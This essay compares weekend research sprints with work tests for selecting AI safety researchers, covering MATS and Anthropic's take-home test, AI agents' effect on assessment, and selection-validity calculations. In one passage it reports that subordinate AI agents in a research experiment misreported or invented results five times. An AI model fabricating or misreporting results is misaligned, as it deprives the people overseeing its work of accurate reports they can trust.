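MATS accepted 15 per cent of the 429 applicants to its winter 2023–24 programme. It said afterwards that rigorous selection made its assessments less noisy but discouraged some promising people from applying. It would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant", because mentors' time was its main constraint. Almost all the mentors it surveyed said that supervising another fellow would have taken time from their own projects. The policy is reasonable for a programme with few places,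 but it doesn't help able people who are put off applying.

Critics also object that the tasks are artificial, since people at MATS won't have to assess research on imaginary nanobots and real engineering projects don't end after five hours. But nobody can have read the relevant papers for an invented scenario beforehand, so it should reward familiarity less than Open Philanthropy's grant evaluation did. An artificial task can still be useful if the people who do well on it also do well at the job, which has to be checked for each test. MATS found that its coding test did not predict mentors' ratings of fellows, but there seems to be no published check of the research-judgement test, the engineering task or Nanda's task.

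A work test can select only from people who apply. Of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's tests, 90 per cent had heard about the job through several sources in its existing networks, and none came from its attempts to contact strangers. Muehlhauser thought that about a quarter of the 58 might not have applied without personal encouragement. Grading without names made the tests fairer, but the applicant pool was still less diverse than Open Philanthropy wanted.

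This is a failure of advertising rather than of work tests, since an organisation can give the same test to people it finds in other ways. But people who pass can still face obstacles. About 30 per cent of the 58 needed a visa to work in the United States, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy found these visas fairly difficult to get.

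## What sprints and tests measure when candidates use AI agents

Sprints and work tests treat finished work as evidence about the person who submitted it. That evidence is weaker now that entrants can use AI agents, which are language models that write, run and fix code over many steps with little supervision. How much weaker it is depends on which parts of the work an agent can do.

### How much of a weekend an agent can do

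METR rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It hires experienced professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and participants at some early AI safety sprints worked 16 hours on average. METR's estimate is rough. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its uncertainty range ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

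METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these tasks are cleaner than real work, because each has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, much like new hires. Sprint entrants start out new to their projects too, so the figure may apply better to a sprint than to a permanent job. But entrants have to decide what the task is before an agent can start on it.

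Agents do less well on everyday research at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 29 per cent of the time at building environments to train or test models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study. Many sprint projects are more like building environments than monitoring training runs.

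Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's figures badly overstate what agents can do in practice. By his calculation, agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A company may need that reliability, but a sprint team can get a lot out of an agent that fails half the time, provided the team notices the failures.

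METR's results for GPT-5, an older model, give an idea of how much repeated attempts help. On tasks near the limit of its abilities, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assuming it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt per task would solve 50 per cent of all the tasks and three attempts per task would solve 62.5 per cent. Candidates would gain the extra 12.5 percentage points only if they could recognise the successful attempt.

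METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving at work that a computer can check but were weaker at work that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Such tests are a common sprint project, and METR paid people for something similar at its 2024 task hackathon. An entrant who designs a useful one in a weekend has probably done something an agent could not have done alone. It would help to know how many human designs METR's staff would also have rejected.

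### Two papers that agents wrote alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects, taking the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

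The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing servers, although the researchers had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers noticed a resemblance to their own early approaches. But the agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. A separate AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims,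 and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

People therefore seem to add most after the first idea fails, when someone has to decide whether the test was too weak and whether to redesign it or start again. A weekend sprint often ends at about that point. A human team whose idea fails on Saturday night also has to write up a small negative result by Sunday, and its report might look much like an agent's, even if the team would have done far better with another month.

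The rejections don't show that an agent would lose a sprint, either. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and applied the standard of a top conference. Sprint judges read several short reports on unfamiliar topics and expect less of them. The persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, which might have earned it a respectable place in a weekend event.

Two papers are very little evidence about how often agents fail. Before the experiment, 12 of the collaborators gave a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance of a weak acceptance or better. At that rate, both papers would fail 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and even at a success rate of 50 per cent, both would fail 25 per cent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and saw much the same problems, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of software caused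 them.

The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Some of the core team were already known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Stronger models have appeared since the experiment. And the agents worked alone, so the experiment can't show how well a beginner does with an agent, which is what sprint organisers would most like to know.

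### Which abilities count for less and which for more

The advantage of knowing the software should shrink most. In the earlier example of a 16-hour sprint, one team needed 14 hours to set up and another needed four, which left the slower team 17 per cent as much working time. If agents cut those set-up times to three hours and one hour, the slower team would have 87 per cent as much. The reduced times are assumptions, but agents are good at set-up work, and a physicist who has never called a language model from code should benefit more than someone who does it for a living.

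Free time may also matter less, since a parent, for example, could leave agents running during dinner. By October, according to iXBT, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day for each OpenAI researcher. At that rate, a solo entrant would get about 90 hours of agent work over a two-day sprint, more than the 80 hours that five people would put in at 16 hours each.

Money would matter more. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, so two days' use would cost more than the $3,430 that the whole Bogotá hub spent. Few weekend projects need that much, but an entrant who can afford to run four agents at once will still try more ideas than one whose free allowance runs out midway through Saturday.

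Checking becomes much more important when candidates use AI agents, and it is hard for judges to see. If an agent needs one hour to produce a result and a person needs two hours to check it, a careful entrant could report about six results in 12 hours, while one who skips the checks could report 12. A sprint that rewards the amount of evidence in a report therefore gives entrants a reason not to check their results. Agents' mistakes are often hard to spot. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. Organisers could ask every team to describe one mistake an agent made and how the team found it.

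Agents can do some of the checking. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents misreported or invented results five times, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. A person probably still needs to do the checks that depend on knowing what the result is for, such as whether a dataset written by hand can support a claim about real users.

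Choosing the question should also count for more, but perhaps less than people hope. Agents can already produce sensible first ideas, so judges should not give too much credit for a plausible question. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at picking promising directions, but they were judging themselves, and one doubted that the advantage would last.

Attractive design is now weaker evidence about candidates, because an agent can typeset a report and draw good-looking graphs in minutes. At an event that reserves its top mark for unusually good design, the mark may mostly reflect what the team asked for. But a report that makes its main point plainly and leaves out what doesn't matter may still be good evidence that its authors understood their result. Both of the agents' papers were hard to follow, even after the researchers asked for a more readable version, and one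 reviewer could not easily separate the noise from the important parts.

Requiring a finished report may also stop filtering out many candidates, since an agent can always produce something to submit. That had not happened by January 2026, when the sprint on AI manipulation received only 70 projects from more than 500 participants. If it does happen, judges will have to read far more reports, and busy reviewers are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

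### Anthropic's take-home test

Employers who use work tests, including Anthropic, have the same problem. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how he wrote and rewrote Anthropic's test for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialised chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them, including several of its best performers, who came straight from undergraduate degrees. Hume calls the test predictive, but his main example is one person, who got by far the highest score in the first batch and soon found a way round a bug that was delaying a launch.

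By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume wrote a second version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. This version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour and stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that no further improvement was possible. When Hume told it what score was achievable, it found the trick it had missed and matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude.

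Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Anthropic normally asks candidates to do take-home tests without AI, but this test had always been an exception. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and that if people were still vital to the real work when they had AI, he should be able to find a test that showed it. He also rejected passing only people who clearly beat Claude. Candidates spend about half the two hours understanding the problem, so anyone trying to steer the model would always be behind, and the best tactic might be to sit and watch.

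His first replacement was a harder problem from his own work, and Claude solved that too. Many engineers have struggled with that problem, so the model had probably seen plenty of examples. He then wrote puzzles that use a tiny, unusual instruction set, inspired by a series of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and his colleagues confirmed that people could still do better than it did. Candidates have to build their own debugging tools, with or without AI, because deciding how much effort to put into tools is part of the test.

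The puzzles look much less like the job. Hume regrets this but concludes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The usual advice is for work tests to copy the job as closely as possible. Early scores match the quality of candidates' previous work, but it is too soon to know whether they predict performance at Anthropic. Hume developed the puzzles against Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

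The first version of the test lasted about 15 months before a model beat it, and the second lasted less than a year. An employer needs roughly that long to hire a group of people and see how they do, so by the time it knows whether a test predicts performance, it may no longer be able to use the test. The same problem affects older evidence, such as the MATS coding scores discussed earlier, which come from cohorts that applied when agents were much weaker.

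People still have an advantage when they have more time. When Anthropic published the original problem for anyone to try without a time limit, the fastest human solution was well ahead of anything Claude had managed, even after many hours. A longer test would therefore separate strong candidates from agents better, but it would also take more of every applicant's time.

### The applicants MATS flagged

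Hume's test was about engineering, but MATS had a similar problem with its nanobot test of research judgement. MATS flagged 24 people, about 6 per cent of those who took the test, for misusing AI tools. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as people with the top grade, who averaged 64.4. Only 3 of the 24 (12 per cent) were on any stream's ranked list, compared with 47 per cent of people with the top grade.

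These scores weaken the argument that AI can't help candidates much on tests of judgement. METR found models weak at designing tests of AI systems, but they seem to be much better at writing answers about a short scenario that are marked against a rubric. Some of the 24 might have scored well without AI, though, and MATS may have been more suspicious of unusually good answers.

Mentors could disregard scores only for the applicants MATS had caught misusing AI. If MATS caught half of those who misused it (an assumption), and the 24 it missed scored about as well as those it caught, the missed applicants could make up more than two-fifths of the 55 people with the top grade. MATS also included the flagged applicants when it calculated the test's AUC. Because they had high scores but few rankings, leaving them out would probably raise the AUC slightly.

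### Banning, allowing or requiring AI

Organisers and employers can ban AI, allow it and ask people to disclose how they used it, or require everyone to use it.

| Policy | What a sprint can still measure | What a work test can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Entrants' own coding and writing, if they obey | Unaided knowledge and reasoning, if someone supervises |
| Allow with disclosure | How well a team chooses a question, directs agents and checks their work, mixed with what it could afford | What a person can do with their usual tools |
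| Require, with the same agent for everyone | How well a team directs and checks an agent, on equal terms | The same, with scores that graders can compare directly |

A ban on AI is almost impossible to enforce at a remote 48-hour sprint, and it would put honest entrants at a disadvantage. At MATS, applicants who followed the rules and met expectations averaged 53 points, 11 fewer than the people MATS flagged. A ban is more practical when someone can watch. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) mention in *Code for All* that JPMorgan and Amazon have used hackathons in their interviews for software engineers, which lets recruiters see how people work as well as what they produce. An employer could also ban AI for a 20-minute conversation about a graph, since researchers have to think quickly in meetings.

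Organisers can easily ask entrants to disclose their use of AI, but the answers are hard to verify, and entrants will understate their use if they expect judges to mark them down. Organisers could collect the disclosure statements with the entries and show them to judges only after scoring. A full record of each team's conversations with its agent is much better evidence, because it shows who had the idea for a control experiment and whether anyone questioned a suspicious number. Judges would not have time to read the records of 200 teams, but an employer could read those of the five it wanted to interview.

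Chen and colleagues applied the strictest version of the third policy in a month-long online hackathon for "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. The 229 participants, in 184 teams of one or two, could not edit the code by hand and had to submit their complete chat histories. Judges scored the quality of the prompts along with functionality, interface design, impact and code readability.

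The event was meant for teaching, and beginners and experienced engineers took part under the same rules. Scoring prompt quality is a less obvious choice for finding researchers, because good prompting habits may change with every new model and a judge could easily reward long, tidy prompts over short ones that worked. In a research sprint, it would be more useful to score what entrants did when the agent returned a bad result.

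Requiring candidates to use AI is fairest when everyone gets the same agent and the same budget. At $100 a person (an assumed figure), a sprint with 300 participants would need $30,000 for agents, more than twice what Apart says such an event costs now. Sponsors could pay, as OpenAI and Runpod did for Parameter Golf.

In a work test, an employer can give every applicant the same agent-written study and ask them to explain which flaw matters most and what to do about it. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. Graders should therefore give most of the marks for picking out the serious flaw and few for a long list. Applicants could also give this task to an agent, so the employer should first try it on the best model available, as Hume did, and drop any question that the model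 answers well.

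## Choosing between a sprint, a work test and both

An organisation that wants new researchers can run a sprint, set a work test, or use a sprint to find people and a test to choose among them. The table compares a typical weekend sprint with a test that applicants take at home.

| | Research sprint | Work test |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Anyone with a free weekend, including people who aren't looking for a job | People who have already applied |
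| Cost per person seen | About $35 to $104, without volunteers' time | Graders' time, plus about $120 if candidates get an assumed $40 an hour for three hours |
| Sameness of the task | Teams choose their own questions | Everyone gets the same task |
| Credit to individuals | Usually shared by a team | Clear, apart from help from AI |
| Resemblance to the job | Close to choosing and finishing a small project | Close to whichever part of the job the employer picks |
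| Burden on candidates | About 16 hours | Often two to five hours |
| Value to those not chosen | A finished report, teammates and contact with the field | Little, unless the employer sends feedback |

Sprints and work tests differ most in whom they reach and least in how closely they resemble the job, since neither shows how someone works over months. Muehlhauser thought that three of the five people Open Philanthropy hired might not have applied without its personal encouragement, but an employer can only encourage people it has heard of. A sprint gives strangers a reason to take part other than getting a job. For example, according to Apart Research, a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics joined METR largely because of its task hackathon.

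Sprints cost little per participant but more per report, and judges assess reports rather than individuals. According to AI Safety México, the Mexican hubs spent about $35 on each of their 65 participants, with free venues and unpaid organisers. That is about $120 for each of the 19 reports, the same as paying one person to take the three-hour work test.

Candidates give up much more time in total for a sprint than for a hiring process that narrows the field in stages. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give effectively, described in 2023 how it hired a research communicator. About 145 people filled in a form meant to take 20 to 60 minutes, 24 took a two-hour test, and five were offered an 11-hour trial, which one turned down. Together they spent roughly 140 to 240 hours, though the charity suspects many took longer over the form. If all 145 had each spent 16 hours on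 a sprint, the total would have been 2,320 hours.

However, sprint entrants get more in return than people who take a work test. Apart Research calls dropping people after a sprint "a feature", because they keep the experience and a report they can show to others. An employer can narrow this gap with little effort by giving feedback. Giving What We Can sent people who took its test their scores, the reviewers' comments and examples of good answers.

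### How much each method gains

The sameness of the task and the clear credit are good reasons to expect a work test to have a higher predictive validity than a sprint. But a sprint may let an organisation choose from more people, which can make up for a less accurate score. Psychologists combine the two effects in a formula, which they often use through the table reprinted in Investing in People's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score*:

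average quality of those chosen = average quality of the pool + validity × average standard score of the fraction taken

A standard score is how many standard deviations someone is above the pool's average. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10 per cent average 1.75 and the top 2 per cent average 2.42.

Suppose that a sprint has a validity of 0.25 and a work test 0.40, and that an organisation wants six people. Nobody has measured the validity of a sprint, and 0.40 is a little above the current estimate of 0.33 for work samples. The top six of 300 sprint entrants (2 per cent) would on average be 0.25 × 2.42 = 0.61 standard deviations better than the pool. The top six of 60 people who sat a work test (10 per cent) would on average be 0.40 × 1.75 = 0.70 standard deviations better than theirs.

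The work test has a slightly larger gain than the sprint, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the test's validity were 0.33, its gain would be only 0.58. Even with 600 entrants, the sprint would have a gain of 0.67, and it would need about 920 entrants to match the test.

The average quality of the pool matters more. If sprint entrants were on average 0.1 standard deviations better than the test-takers, the sprint would match the work test, at 0.71. With entrants 0.3 better, it would reach 0.91, and with entrants 0.3 worse, it would fall to 0.31. The last case is probably the most common when an employer needs someone who can start work now, because people who take a work test have often passed a CV screen, whereas many sprint entrants are beginners. A fellowship that trains people selects more for potential, and there the gap between the pools may be smaller.

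The sprint's gain of 0.61 is also optimistic, because it was calculated as if all 300 people submit something. If only 120 do, and finishing is unrelated to ability, the best six are the top 5 per cent of the reports, and the gain falls to 0.52.

Some winners will turn the job down. If half do, the organiser has to invite the top 4 per cent to fill the same places, which lowers the gain from 0.61 to 0.54. The strongest people are more likely to decline because they have other offers. In an example from personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a guide to a software package, 70 per cent of candidates accept and better ones are somewhat less likely to. The average standard score falls from 1.40 among those offered a job to 1.30 among those who take it.

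### What a second score adds

If everyone does both a sprint and a work test, the organiser can combine the scores. The combined validity depends on the validity of each score (*a* and *b*) and the correlation between them (*c*):

combined validity = √[(*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²)]

With validities of 0.25 for the sprint and 0.40 for the work test, and an assumed correlation of 0.15 between them, the combined validity is √(0.1925/0.9775) = 0.44. The best weighting counts the test about twice as much as the sprint, but equal weights would give 0.43, so organisers don't need to get the weights exactly right.

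Adding the sprint score to the work test raises the validity only from 0.40 to 0.44, and even that gain depends on the two scores being nearly unrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, the combined validity would be only 0.404. An organiser who plans to use both should therefore choose a work test that measures something the sprint measures badly, such as how well someone finds faults in another person's experiment.

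### Why a strict first cut loses good people

Testing everyone is expensive, so most organisers would hold the sprint first and test only the best entrants. How many they test makes a big difference. The figures below use the same assumptions, with 300 people competing for six places and each submitting a report alone. In every row except the first, the organiser makes the final choice by combining the sprint and test scores.

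| Who takes the work test | Tests to grade | Average gain of the six chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.61 |
| Top 12 in the sprint | 12 | 0.84 |
| Top 30 | 30 | 0.97 |
| Top 60 | 60 | 1.03 |
| Top 150 | 150 | 1.07 |
| Everyone | 300 | 1.07 |

The gains would be slightly lower in practice, because the formula assumes a very large pool. Testing 30 people after a sprint does as well as testing all 300 without one (0.40 × 2.42 = 0.97). There is almost no reason to test more than half of the pool.

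Testing only the best 12 from the sprint is a mistake, because it would miss, on average, five or six of the six people who would have scored highest on the test. Testing 60 would still miss about four of them, and testing 150 about two. If the organiser instead tested all 300 first and invited the best 12 to a sprint, the gain would be 1.05, compared with 0.84 for running the sprint first, because the strict cut would use the more accurate score.

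De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, calculated the results of many such sequences for 1,000 applicants. When a reasoning test and a structured interview were equally valid, their order hardly affected the quality of those chosen (0.525 and 0.528), but selection cost about $80,000 with the cheaper reasoning test first and $116,000 with the interview first. Quality fell from 0.53 to 0.47 when they put the strictest cut on a weaker measure, a conscientiousness questionnaire. They recommend being stricter on the more valid measure and using all the earlier scores in later decisions.

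Organisers who ignore the earlier scores can even do worse by adding a better test. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) gives the example of a government that treats the 5 per cent of people whom a rough test rates as most at risk from an infection. If it instead gives the top 10 per cent a second test, with errors 20 per cent smaller, and treats the half rated most at risk on that test, the people it treats are at lower risk on average than before. This happens because the government has to lower the cut-off on the first test to have enough people for the second, and then ignores the first scores.

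Their example also assumes that errors cannot exceed a fixed size, so nobody outside the riskiest quarter of the population could have scored high enough to be treated under the old rule. A high sprint score doesn't guarantee that someone is a strong candidate, which is why a second stage helps a lot in the table above. Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that a long series of lenient stages comes close to perfect selection. This supports Apart's approach of watching people over several stages, as long as the early ones are not too strict.

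A strict first cut also makes mistakes hard to detect, because mentors never see the people it rejects and might have liked some of them. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* found that the program's combined application score predicted mentors' choices very well across all applicants, but mostly because mentors almost never ranked people below the bar. Among those who reached the third stage, the score's AUC was about 0.68.

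Employers still have to weigh accuracy against cost. *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions* (Ock and Oswald, 2018) found in simulations that giving every applicant every test led to better hires and was worth the extra money in most of the conditions tried. In an example from the personnelSelectionUtility guide, 500 people apply for 100 jobs, and interviewing only the best quarter cuts the cost from $500,000 to $162,500. In the guide's main simulation, this cheaper process came out about $237,000 ahead, but when the same case was repeated with fewer simulated applicants, interviewing everyone came out about $429,000 ahead. The saving is certain, but the simulations are too small to show whether it outweighs the loss in quality.

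### Which to use for which purpose

A sprint is the better choice for finding unknown people, provided the organiser treats a good report as a reason to look further and a poor one as very weak evidence. The organiser should follow up with far more people than there are places for. A two-hour test for the top fifth or so would find some of the people who scored lower than they deserved because of their team, topic or judges. Organisers who already have plenty of good applicants gain much less from a sprint. Open Philanthropy, for example, had more than a hundred applicants with very strong CVs in 2018.

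A work test is usually better than a sprint for filling one post, because it is hard to justify asking hundreds of people for a weekend each when only one can get the job. The test doesn't have to be long. Giving What We Can thought it had arguably learned more from its two-hour test than from its 11-hour trial, which it found too intense. A sprint makes sense for a single post if the sprint's task is the job itself, as it was when METR needed people to write tasks for testing AI models.

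It makes sense to use both a sprint and a work test when choosing a cohort of fellows. If a programme takes 30 people out of 300, the gain is 0.44 with the sprint alone, 0.70 with the test alone and 0.78 with both. Unlike an employer with a single post, a programme can take a chance on a few people with one excellent score and one poor one. Many good applicants will never have entered a sprint, so the programme should give everyone the test and count a sprint report as extra evidence for those who have one. Mentors can read the reports for signs of shared interests. MATS makes its final offers by matching mentors' rankings of applicants with applicants' rankings of mentors, and a report on a mentor's subject would help with that matching.

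### A follow-up study

The validity of 0.25 for sprints is a guess, and an organiser could replace it with a measurement. The study would have four steps.

1. At registration, ask everyone for permission to follow their career and record their previous experience. Score every report and keep all the marks, with a note of who worked on what and who submitted nothing.
2. Have a second panel mark the same reports without seeing the names or the first panel's marks, to measure the scores' reliability.
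3. Give all the finalists the same work test. Also pay a random sample of the other entrants to take it.
4. After two years, trace winners and non-winners alike. Researchers who don't know the sprint scores should rate a piece of each person's work, and the organiser should decide in advance how to count people who have left the field.

The random sample is needed because selection could hide a real link among the finalists, as it can among MATS fellows. Simulations in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* show that rejecting even 5 per cent of applicants can distort the correlation.

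The organiser should also offer a few fellowship places by lottery to lower-scoring teams, so that it can compare higher and lower scorers who had the same support.

A study would need about 120 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. At $120 per person, the three-hour tests would cost $14,400, slightly more than Apart spends on a large sprint.

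The study needs more people when participants work in teams or can't be traced later. Members of a team share one score, so three teammates provide less information than three people working alone. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between teammates' later performance, the study needs about 200 people in teams of three. If a quarter of them can't be traced, it has to start with about 265. Apart's June 2026 sprint was big enough. It received 216 reports, which would mean about 490 people if teams everywhere were the same size as in Bogotá.

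Detecting a weaker correlation of 0.15 would take about 350 people working alone, or about 740 after the same allowances for teams and drop-outs. The organiser would have to combine at least two large sprints and have both marked the same way.
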